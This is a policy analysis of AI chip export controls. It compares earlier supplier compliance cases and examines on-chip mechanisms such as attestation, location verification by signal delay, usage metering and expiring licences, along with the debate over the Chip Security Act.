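The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons, and lets international inspectors into civilian chemical plants. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 members had over 90% of America's capacity to make basic chemicals, supported the treaty for more than a decade, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. One of its leaders said senators were surprised to hear this from the chemical industry "of all people" (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

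The companies worried most that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Fred Webber, the association's president, told the Senate in April 1997 that the industry had at first shared many of the concerns of the treaty's critics. *Industry, business support CWC* reports that the industry then helped write the rules on inspections and record-keeping and tested them repeatedly at real plants. The Commerce Department also tested its reporting forms on chemical companies and revised them after hearing their comments. About 2,000 American companies would have duties under the treaty, most of them little more than paperwork.

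Staying out of the treaty would have cost the American chemical industry more than complying with it. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so American exporters would have lost sales if the Senate had rejected it. Webber warned of losing "hundreds of millions in overseas sales", according to *Business backs the CWC*, and President Clinton made the same argument. Even a loss of $600 million, though, would have been only 1% of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports.

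Critics suspected a less admirable motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry might be hoping to increase its sales of dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran, because the treaty encourages trade for peaceful purposes. That may have appealed to some companies, but the association had backed the treaty since before negotiators finished it. Chemical companies also had good reason to want the treaty to protect their reputations, because Iraq had used poison gas in the 1980s, made partly with ingredients from Western suppliers.

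The treaty also required these companies to give up almost nothing they sold. It banned chemical weapons, which the association's members didn't make for the market, and let them keep selling fertiliser and plastics.

### When suppliers cooperated

| Supplier | Cost of complying | Did rivals face the same limit? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | $28 million of sales | On paper, with weak enforcement | Lied to officials |
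| Silicon Graphics | One sale of four computers | Yes | Sold without a licence |
| Hughes and Loral | Greater risk of failed launches | Only partly | Shared data without permission |
| Chemical makers | Forms and inspections | Yes, in every member country | Backed the treaty |

Suppliers tended to cooperate when the cost was low, the rules also applied to competitors, staying out carried a real penalty, and they had a reputation to protect. The chemical industry met all four conditions, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. Applying the same rules to competitors was not enough by itself, because Silicon Graphics sold to Chelyabinsk-70 without a licence while IBM and Hewlett-Packard, under the same rules, applied for one and were refused.

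Legal liability did little to prevent the illegal sales because the fines were small and the chance of getting caught seemed low. Norwegian police later found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 controllers since 1974, and for most of that time nobody stopped it. Two of the illegal sales cases became public through a failed blackmail attempt and a minister's boasting. Suppose Toshiba Machine's managers had known that the whole group would lose a year of American sales if they were discovered, and that those sales were about as profitable as the Soviet contracts. The deal would then have been a bad one for Toshiba even if the chance of discovery was little more than 1%. A government can therefore deter a large supplier with fairly modest inspections if the penalty is large and believable, and if the people who approve the sale expect it to affect them.

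Reputation influenced suppliers mainly after they had been exposed. Toshiba apologised and Silicon Graphics promised new procedures only after newspapers reported what had happened. Reputation works better as a deterrent when the public already associates a product with something horrible, as it did with chemical weapons. So far, AI chips don't have that reputation.

These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how often suppliers cooperate. Three are famous because something went wrong. A company that quietly turns down a suspicious order rarely draws a Senate investigation, so suppliers' overall record is probably better than in these cases. Choosing other cases would also change the picture. For example, the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, would add a case of resistance to restrictions inside the product itself.

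### How AI chips differ

AI chips are far more numerous than the older products. Toshiba Machine sold eight milling machines, and China bought 77 American high-performance computers between January 1996 and September 1997. Reuters' figure of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is nearly 8,000 times the number of those computers. If officials couldn't keep up with 700 inspections in 2002, they can't visit every AI chip. They could visit every large cluster, though, because few sites have enough chips for a frontier training run.

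The products also age at different speeds. A good milling machine can be useful for decades. Supercomputers aged much faster. A computer rated at 7,000 MTOPS needed a licence for export to China in 1996, but by 2004 that was within the normal range for a new desktop. AI chips are beginning to age in a similar way. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, which is over the main threshold of 4,800. Suppliers can therefore argue for higher limits, as computer makers did in the 1990s. But better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, which is a reason to lower the limits. Both arguments will probably get stronger every year.

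Fast ageing also makes delay more expensive for the seller. An AI chip loses a good part of its value during a year's wait for a licence, while a machine tool remains much the same product. Chip suppliers therefore have more reason than machine-tool companies to lobby against slow licensing, or to sell to someone else.

Market concentration both helps and weakens the controls. Huawei can't yet make enough chips to take Nvidia's sales as Komatsu took Caterpillar's, so for now the lost-market argument is weaker for AI chips than it was for satellites. But concentration also makes a supplier hard to punish. Toshiba escaped an import ban largely because American companies needed its parts. Milhollin said that Energy Department officials feared penalties against Silicon Graphics because they needed its computers to maintain America's nuclear weapons. Nearly every large AI company needs Nvidia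 more than IBM ever needed Toshiba, so a threat to shut Nvidia out of the American market wouldn't be believable. The government could believably threaten to penalise individual managers or withdraw licences for particular countries.

Toshiba's forbidden sales were only about 0.1% of the group's annual revenue. China's share of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue is also small, at 2%. Toshiba's example suggests that a small share offers little reassurance, because the temptation is greatest for whichever part of the business needs the sale. Kongsberg sold about 30% of its control systems to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Kongsberg's equivalent in the AI chip trade is more likely to be a distributor or a small cloud company with one big Chinese customer than Nvidia itself.

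The chemical treaty is the most hopeful precedent and the hardest to copy. No AI chip treaty binds Huawei as well as Nvidia, and a ban on sales to China covers the product Nvidia makes. Rules that only require suppliers to check their customers and keep records are much closer to what the chemical companies accepted, especially if every competitor has to follow them.

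## How controls built into AI chips would work

Inspectors can't visit every AI chip, so researchers have looked for ways to make the chips do some of the checking. A built-in control is a feature of a chip, its firmware or its software that reports or limits where or how someone uses the chip. (Firmware is the low-level software that runs the hardware itself.)

Two reports from January 2024 set out many of the ideas. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that built-in controls could stop or limit unauthorised use of export-controlled chips. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described in detail licences that expire and limits on how many chips someone can link together. The list has since grown, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers 20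 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them or enforcing limits.

Built-in controls could serve two purposes. To enforce export rules, a government mainly needs to know where a chip is and who has it. To check that developers are following safety rules, or that countries are keeping an agreement to limit training runs, it needs to know what the chips are computing, which is much harder to find out.

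### Keys, secure boot and attestation

Most of these controls need a private key inside the chip. For each chip, the manufacturer creates two linked numbers, called a private key and a public key, and fuses the private key permanently into the silicon. The chip uses the private key to sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that chip. This is ordinary technology, and the German chipmaker Infineon already installs a key at the factory so that customers can confirm a chip's origin even without a paper trail, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

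The chip also has to run the right firmware. In secure boot, a small program that nobody can alter starts first and checks the vendor's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. That piece checks the one after it, and so on. An owner can't simply install firmware that leaves out a control, because only the vendor can sign it. But old firmware is also genuinely signed and may have known flaws, so the chip must refuse to go back to earlier versions. Nvidia's H100 appears to have this protection, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that it probably isn't secure enough and that new chips could be needed.

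With these parts in place, a chip can produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or the software it runs:

1. A verifier sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip computes a hash of its firmware and settings. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the original changes.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number together with its private key.
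4. The verifier checks the signature against the vendor's list of genuine chips, and the hash against the vendor's list of approved firmware.

The random number stops an owner from recording one good answer and sending it again later.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip is running particular firmware. It doesn't show where the chip is, who is using it or what it is computing, so an H100 in Shenzhen can pass as easily as one in Texas. Attestation also depends heavily on the vendor. Nvidia runs a service that compares each GPU's evidence with the company's own reference files. Intel's attestation service checks the CPU's evidence but sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.

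Attestation is the most mature built-in control, because companies that rent GPUs already use it to confirm that a machine will keep their data private. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software supports attestation only on Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), although H100s also have keys.

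### Location verification by signal delay

Location verification is a check that a chip is where its owner says it is. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, found that the most promising way to do this was to time the chip's answers. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time limits how far away the chip can be:

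maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km per millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's signed answer 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip must be within 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just across the strait in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 2 × 2,600 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 milliseconds. If the answer arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip isn't in Shenzhen. In practice, internet signals travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, which raises the minimum from Shenzhen to 26 milliseconds.

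Adding delay can only make a chip look farther away. Slow routers, detours and busy processors lengthen a signal's round trip, and an owner can lengthen it on purpose, but nobody can make it shorter than the time light needs to cover the distance. *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems* relies on the same fact to locate computers whose owners may lie. A smuggler can therefore use delay to hide which Chinese city a chip is in, but not to make it look as if it were still in Johor.

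A slow answer proves little, however, because an honest customer's chip may also answer slowly over a bad connection. An unsigned technical proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that each landmark measure the delay about 20 times and keep the shortest result, which contains the least accidental delay. The proposed system would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

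Real traffic rarely takes the most direct route, so the distance limit set by the speed of light is often too loose to be much help. Landmarks can produce tighter estimates by pinging one another to measure how long messages normally take in a region, then combining results from several directions. The unsigned proposal cites experiments that achieved accuracy of about 100 km, with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. Voltgrid News reports an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km). That is good enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

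These tighter estimates are also easier to cheat. An unusually direct private line can carry signals faster than is normal for a region, though not faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also warn that someone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a protocol that still works when some participants are dishonest.

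The method assumes that the answer comes from the chip itself. A GPU usually can't run the protocol alone, so the server's main processor relays the GPU's signed messages. If someone extracted the chip's private key, a decoy left in Johor could answer in its place. Extracting the key would take physical access and expensive equipment, so this is a bigger worry with a government than with an ordinary smuggler.

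Location verification has other gaps. A chip can't respond while it is in a box or a warehouse, which is when much smuggling happens, so a regulator has to treat long silence as a warning sign. Chips that haven't been smuggled rarely go silent for good. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If a tenth of a customer's chips stopped responding, breakdowns would be unlikely to explain it. The regulator also needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be, and the method can't detect a Chinese customer who is renting the chip remotely.

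Satellite positioning is an alternative, but GPS signals don't pass easily through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that newer satellite services with authenticated signals may be harder to fake. Mark Tehranipoor, a co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, described another approach to Semiconductor Engineering, in which neighbouring systems ping one another. This shows only that machines sold together are still together, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

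Location verification differs from geofencing, which slows or disables a chip outside an approved area. A geofenced chip has to work out its own location and check that the landmarks it relies on are genuine, because an owner could otherwise set up false ones inside the data centre. Geofencing also creates a way to switch chips off, which has drawn much more opposition than location verification.

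### How well location verification works now

Transformer reported that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers rented from Google. Nvidia has since built its own version, which is optional software that measures delays in communication with the company's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. IAPS researchers estimated that the firmware for a wider system would cost less than $1 million to develop. They thought that 100 to 500 landmarks would be enough, at about $25,000 each per year. The landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, and the higher figure is about what Nvidia earns in 15 minutes.

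CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". It concludes that timed pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the best available approach, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the report with two colleagues, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that they had tested cost-effectiveness by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This is good evidence that pings are cheaper, but any such model relies on a guess about how many smugglers would learn to evade them.

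A vendor has to supply the signed firmware and confirm which keys belong to genuine chips, but someone else can run the landmarks. CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid a conflict of interest.

### Usage metering

A meter is a counter in the chip that adds up the operations the chip performs and reports the total in a signed message. In the earlier example of a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations on 32,000 H100s, each chip's meter would rise by about 3 × 10²¹ operations. A regulator that collected the readings from all of a company's chips could see whether the company had done enough computing for such a run.

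The total, like a cloud company's rental records, wouldn't show whether a company had trained one huge model or answered customers' questions. A signed total would still be valuable for an agreement to slow AI development. Dean and Larsen's proposal depends on companies' own logs of GPU-hours, and an auditor could check those logs against the meters to see whether a company had left anything out.

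*Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that attestation can verify only what a chip can measure, such as operations, running time or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). A limit of 10²⁵ operations could therefore be built into a chip, but a ban on harmful uses could not, because someone outside the chip has to decide what counts as harm.

GPUs already have counters that programmers use to find out why their code is slow. These could serve as a trustworthy meter only if the chip's owner couldn't reset them or run work they don't record. Firmware could probably provide a rough version on recent chips, but a meter that a hostile government couldn't defeat would require new chips.

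### Licences that expire

A meter only reports, but a chip could also stop working when the meter reaches a limit. Kulp and colleagues at RAND called their version "offline licensing". It would work like this:

1. An authority signs a licence that names a particular chip and allows it a certain amount of computing.
2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. It can arrive by email or on a memory stick, so the data centre doesn't need a permanent connection to the authority.
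3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. At zero, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

An H100 running at its full rated speed of about 990 × 10¹² operations per second would perform about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds). If each licence covered that amount, someone who diverted a newly licensed chip would get at most 90 days of full-speed use from it. Shorter licences would make smuggling less worthwhile, but would also make it more likely that a late renewal shut down an honest customer's chips. *Resourced Authority* proposes renewing licences online well ahead of time and checking the limits locally, so that contacting the authority never delays a running model.

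Expiring licences could help enforce export controls or safety rules. For export control, the authority would refuse to renew licences for chips that had gone missing. Under a safety rule, it might refuse to renew them for a developer that hadn't tested its last model. In both cases, whoever holds the signing key controls renewal, which could be a company, a regulator or several parties who have to sign together.

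Chipmakers have built similar limits for commercial reasons. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence. In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a graphics card that ran at about half speed when it detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks, the company accidentally published software that removed the limit. Neither product had to resist a determined government, which an AI chip licence might have to do.

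No AI chip on sale has a licensing system of the kind RAND described. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that recent surveys describe most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals that engineers couldn't yet build. It also criticizes most of the proposals because they can only turn a chip on or off, and suggests circuits that normally let the chip run at full speed but can slow it by varying amounts.

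### Limits on linking chips together

Limiting how fast chips exchange data could block large training runs while still allowing small jobs. In RAND's "fixed set" design, each chip belongs to a group. Chips check one another's signed identities when they connect, then exchange data at full speed within the group and very slowly with anything outside it.

Suppose two groups of chips each hold a copy of a model with a trillion parameters and have to exchange updates after every training step. At 2 bytes per parameter, each update is 2 terabytes. If each group can send out only 1 gigabyte per second in total, one exchange takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges would take more than six years.

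But developers can train models in ways that need less communication between chips. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind successfully trained small language models on separate groups of chips that exchanged updates only about once every 500 steps. In the example, this would cut the waiting time from six years to less than five days. A cluster limit that works today may therefore need tightening as training methods improve, which may not be possible on chips already sold.

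The slower links on Nvidia's A800 and H800 were a crude limit of this kind, and they didn't stop DeepSeek from training V3. A fixed set could be much stricter because it would limit only traffic leaving the set, but it would require changes to the chip's networking hardware and the vendor's cooperation in assigning chips to sets. It is most useful for limiting training runs and might barely affect buyers who want chips to run finished models.

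### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Each mechanism described so far enforces or reports one kind of thing, and a government would have to choose the rule before the factory made the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general system, usually called FlexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

A FlexHEG puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much smaller processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this processor as a supervisor that monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers. It could count operations, check which model is running, keep the chip within an agreed limit and sign a statement that the owner has followed the rules. The statement needn't reveal the model or its training data. The rules are software, so the parties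 to an agreement could update them later.

For example, two countries might agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it has passed a safety test. The supervisors in a cluster would identify one another, add up the operations in the same training run and halt the run near the limit unless the developer supplied a signed test certificate. This combines attestation, metering, licensing and cluster control. It requires the supervisors to detect which operations belong to a single run, which a developer might try to disguise as several smaller jobs.

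*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers several ways to build the system. A company could put the supervisor on the chip, add it to existing hardware, or adapt the network interface controller, which handles data going in and out. The advantage of putting the supervisor in the path of the data is that it can hold back anything that breaks the rules instead of reporting it afterwards.

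FlexHEG would suit an agreement between rivals better than the other mechanisms. To enforce its own export rules, the United States only has to trust Nvidia's key. China would have little reason to accept that key as proof of what American labs were doing, and the United States wouldn't accept Huawei's. Both governments would need to examine the supervisor's design and agree to any change in its rules.

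FlexHEG is still a concept. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the full version would mostly have to go into new chips, though perhaps some features could be added to old ones. If engineers built it, other controls would become much easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location verification to a working FlexHEG would take less than a year, but points out that a strong FlexHEG would make location verification unnecessary, because its rules would apply wherever the chip was.

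### What an outsider could add without the vendor

Nearly every control described so far requires the vendor to sign firmware or redesign a chip. Outsiders such as regulators and auditors have some options, but fewer than the vendor.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips without using the vendor's keys. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly between chips. A random number changes the details of the race, so an owner can't reuse an old answer.

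The researchers ran the program 480 times on 24 rented H200s. For each chip, they used eight runs as a reference and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised that to 100%. The results are impressive, but 24 chips is a tiny sample, and they still need to test whether the fingerprints still match after changes in temperature or a move to another building.

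Timing is a bigger problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of just 1% would cause an error of 29 milliseconds, or more than 4,000 km. Tee and Happel recognise that the program's running time would need to be very consistent, and that nobody must be able to run it faster or simulate the chip. For now, fingerprinting is better for identifying a chip during an inspection than for locating it from a distance. It also requires someone to record each chip's fingerprint when they are sure they have the right chip, ideally before sale.

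An outsider could check what a cluster computes by putting recording devices on its network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, proposes keeping a compact record of all the data going in and out. The operator would declare what it had run, and a checker could later test parts of that declaration against the record. This needs the operator's permission but no change to the chips. It can't reveal a second cluster the operator never declared, so it works best alongside an accurate count of chips.

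A regulator can also simply ask to see some chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If a fraction f of a customer's chips has gone missing and the regulator asks for n of them, the chance of choosing at least one missing chip is roughly:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of a customer's chips are missing, asking for 30 gives a 96% chance of catching the problem, however many chips the customer has. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but CSET's researchers think mail-in inspections aren't secure enough. An owner might send a different chip with a copied serial number, so inspectors would need to switch the chip on and check its attestation. That check again depends on the vendor's key, though a fingerprint could one day replace it.

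### Engineering lead times

| Mechanism | What it needs | Vendor's help | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Key in the chip, signed firmware | Essential | In commercial use |
| Delay-based location | Firmware or software, landmark servers | Needed for keys and firmware | Working on some chips |
| GPU fingerprinting | Software | Helpful | Small prototype |
| Traffic recording | Devices on network cables | Not needed | Research |
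| Metering | Firmware for a rough version, new silicon for a secure one | Essential | Counters exist, secure meters don't |
| Expiring licences | Secure counter, probably new silicon | Essential | Proposal for AI chips |
| Cluster limits | New networking hardware or firmware | Essential | Crude fixed limits only |
| FlexHEG | Mostly new silicon, with some retrofits | Needed for the full version | Concept |

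Estimates of how long delay-based location verification would take vary widely. IAPS researchers thought it might take as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald allow about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave two to four years in June 2025. The estimates probably differ partly because they assume different standards. A system that catches careless smugglers can use the keys already in the chips, which is why AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. A system that two rival governments could rely on would have to withstand attacks by either of them.

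According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Act's 2025 version gave companies 180 days to comply, while the March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism. That mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or physical inspections. Neither deadline would leave time to redesign a chip, since a major design change usually takes two to three years. If Nvidia began work on a secure meter or a FlexHEG at the end of 2026, the first chips with it would probably arrive in 2029.

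Once new chips had built-in controls, they would make up most of the world's computing capacity fairly quickly. If total capacity doubled every year, chips sold before the controls were introduced would account for only an eighth of it after three years. But those older chips would still work, and there are already enough of them for hundreds of simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

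## Whether built-in controls are feasible and who decides

Nvidia could probably make a basic location check work on its newest chips within a year or so. Two separate questions are whether customers would keep buying the chips and whether anyone with the power to require the check wants to do so. People on both sides of the debate often answer one of these three questions and treat the other two as settled.

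### Technical, commercial and political feasibility

A control is technically feasible if engineers can build it and it holds up against likely attackers. It is commercially feasible if suppliers can include it without losing too many sales. It is politically feasible if the governments and companies that must consent to it will do so. A control can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, engineers might build a good location check, but Congress might drop the bill that requires it. Customers might not object to a secure meter for a future treaty, but the meter might still be years from working.

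The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), whose members include Nvidia, combined technical and commercial objections when it opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It said it couldn't support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing such features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. A trial on real chips would test whether the mechanisms work but reveal little about whether customers trust them.

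Supporters of the bill make a similar mistake in the other direction. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes Nvidia calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It treats this as an admission that the industry's objections are a delaying tactic. But Nvidia had granted only that engineers could build the software. It could consistently also believe that a legal mandate would drive away customers.

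Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, cosponsored the bill. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the bill's tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster was describing private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment. Still, his account is easy to believe because Nvidia was already offering software that does much of this tracking.

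### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill has become much milder since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The table compares the original text, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), with the version Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the defence bill a year later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
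|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Location check on the chip | Required | One of several options |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause on them | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require them |
| Study of ways to verify what chips compute | Required | No longer listed |
| Study of ways to alter how smuggled chips work | Required | No longer listed |
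| Waiver to protect American competitiveness | None | Commerce may grant one |

Under the later text, every exported data-centre AI chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern. Commerce could accept any of these:

- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular written confirmations from an American company, or another company Commerce trusts, that it still has all its chips;
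- location checks that time the chip's answers to a trusted server;
- any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence.

The U.S. House of Representatives moved away from a pure tracking mandate fairly early, with a July 2025 draft that already listed inspections and written confirmations. Commerce could now carry out the Act without adding anything to the chips, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The written confirmations would suit the hyperscalers very well. Amazon might only have to sign a statement about its chips in Malaysia, while a local competitor had to run tracking software or admit inspectors.

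A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which is slightly too strong. The relevant clause means only that the Act does not mandate kill switches, or location checks that need new hardware. Another clause leaves Commerce's other powers under export law unchanged, so the Act does not ban kill switches altogether.

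The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. The bill's supporters want it included in the annual defence bill, which Congress hasn't yet passed. If it becomes law at the end of December 2026, Commerce will have until about the end of July 2027 to report which mechanisms it prefers, and until the end of 2027 to require them. Any stronger mechanisms might not take effect until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to impose them. Rehman thinks this is far too slow, given how fast AI is advancing.

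Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which could give an owner time to prepare. Some evidence supports this concern. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek used banned Blackwell chips first installed in data centres in other countries. According to the report, the chips passed inspection there before the equipment was taken apart and shipped to China. A surprise visit a month later might have found the equipment missing.

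The changes to the bill have removed some of the parts most useful for AI safety. An agreement to limit large training runs needs a way to verify what chips are computing, and Congress would no longer order a study of such verification. The Act also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so it would provide no information about the clusters where American labs do most of their training. It would let Commerce keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, but Rehman argues that Commerce should be required to keep one because it could later help verify a treaty.

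### The dispute over backdoors

The fear of kill switches had some basis. Before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Foster wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting up. Foster said Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

This claim about what Nvidia could build was meant to reassure Congress, but Beijing used it to cast suspicion on the company's existing chips. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July 2025, it cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). The regulator offered no public evidence that the H20 contained such a feature.

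Nvidia answered less than a week later with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which had to assure Beijing that the company's chips had no hidden controls and persuade Washington that they shouldn't have any. Its argument against such controls is roughly that governments are considering built-in ways to disable chips, and that attackers will eventually exploit any such mechanism. Nvidia added that its chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic control systems, and compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

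This is a strong argument against a remote kill switch. If one key could stop millions of chips, a hostile government would spend a great deal to steal it. In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates, which criminals then used to make malware look like Nvidia software.

Nvidia's argument against kill switches doesn't apply to a location check, because answering a ping doesn't let anyone shut the chip down. The check can also use keys and signed firmware that Nvidia's chips already have, so it doesn't need a new master key. Nvidia itself wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* noted at the time that the bill in Congress wouldn't mandate kill switches. Nvidia's argument was a good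 reply to Foster's original plan, but readers could easily mistake it for a reply to the bill.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that opposes the bill, argues that even location checks would create new vulnerabilities. They might, because any extra software can have bugs, and a government register of large chip clusters would interest spies and anyone choosing targets for a drone attack. These risks deserve attention, but customers accept similar ones when they install software that reports each chip's temperature and power use.

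A better objection is that tracking could lead to more intrusive controls, a fear that Export Compliance Daily reported among some technology policy experts. Foster has given that fear some support by telling MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. This is close to the expiring licences that some safety researchers want, and the security argument applies to it much more strongly than to tracking. Its supporters would need to explain who holds the signing key and what happens if someone steals it.

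### Whether foreign buyers would go elsewhere

Suppliers also argue that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to Washington. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* grants that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify location, but warns that a government mandate would give the impression that American control over AI hardware is deepening. On this view, who orders the check matters more than what it does, so a cloud company might happily use a tool to find its own servers but resent the same tool if the US government required it.

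That seems plausible, but the extra distrust may be small. A buyer in Malaysia already knows that the US government can deny it chips, investigate it and put it on the Entity List. A location check adds little to that dependence, and it could help an honest buyer prove its honesty. Governments that want sovereign AI may well be more sensitive about such checks than cloud companies are.

China is the clearest exception. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese government condemned the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two related bills into the defence bill. Compulsory tracking would give Beijing another reason, or at least another excuse, to keep Nvidia's chips out. Nvidia expects no revenue from data-centre chips there for now, so being kept out would cost it less than it would have in 2024.

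Lost trust reduces a supplier's sales only if buyers have another good option. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025) argued in a letter that Chinese chipmakers could market their products as "tracking-free". The concern has a precedent, since European satellite makers once advertised their freedom from American controls in much the same way. But Huawei can't make enough chips even for China, and many governments that distrust American hardware distrust Chinese hardware too. The objection will get stronger if Chinese production catches up. The June 2026 text allows for this by letting Commerce waive the requirement if foreign chips become plentiful enough to make it an undue burden. Commerce would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

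Supporters predict the opposite effect on sales. In June 2026 six companies wrote to congressional leaders that the Act would bring chipmakers "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. These companies could gain business from a law that requires tracking, since Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, quoting the same report, describes them as specialists in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology. GeoComply, which co-wrote its paper in favour of the Act with an advocacy group, could also benefit because it sells location checks.

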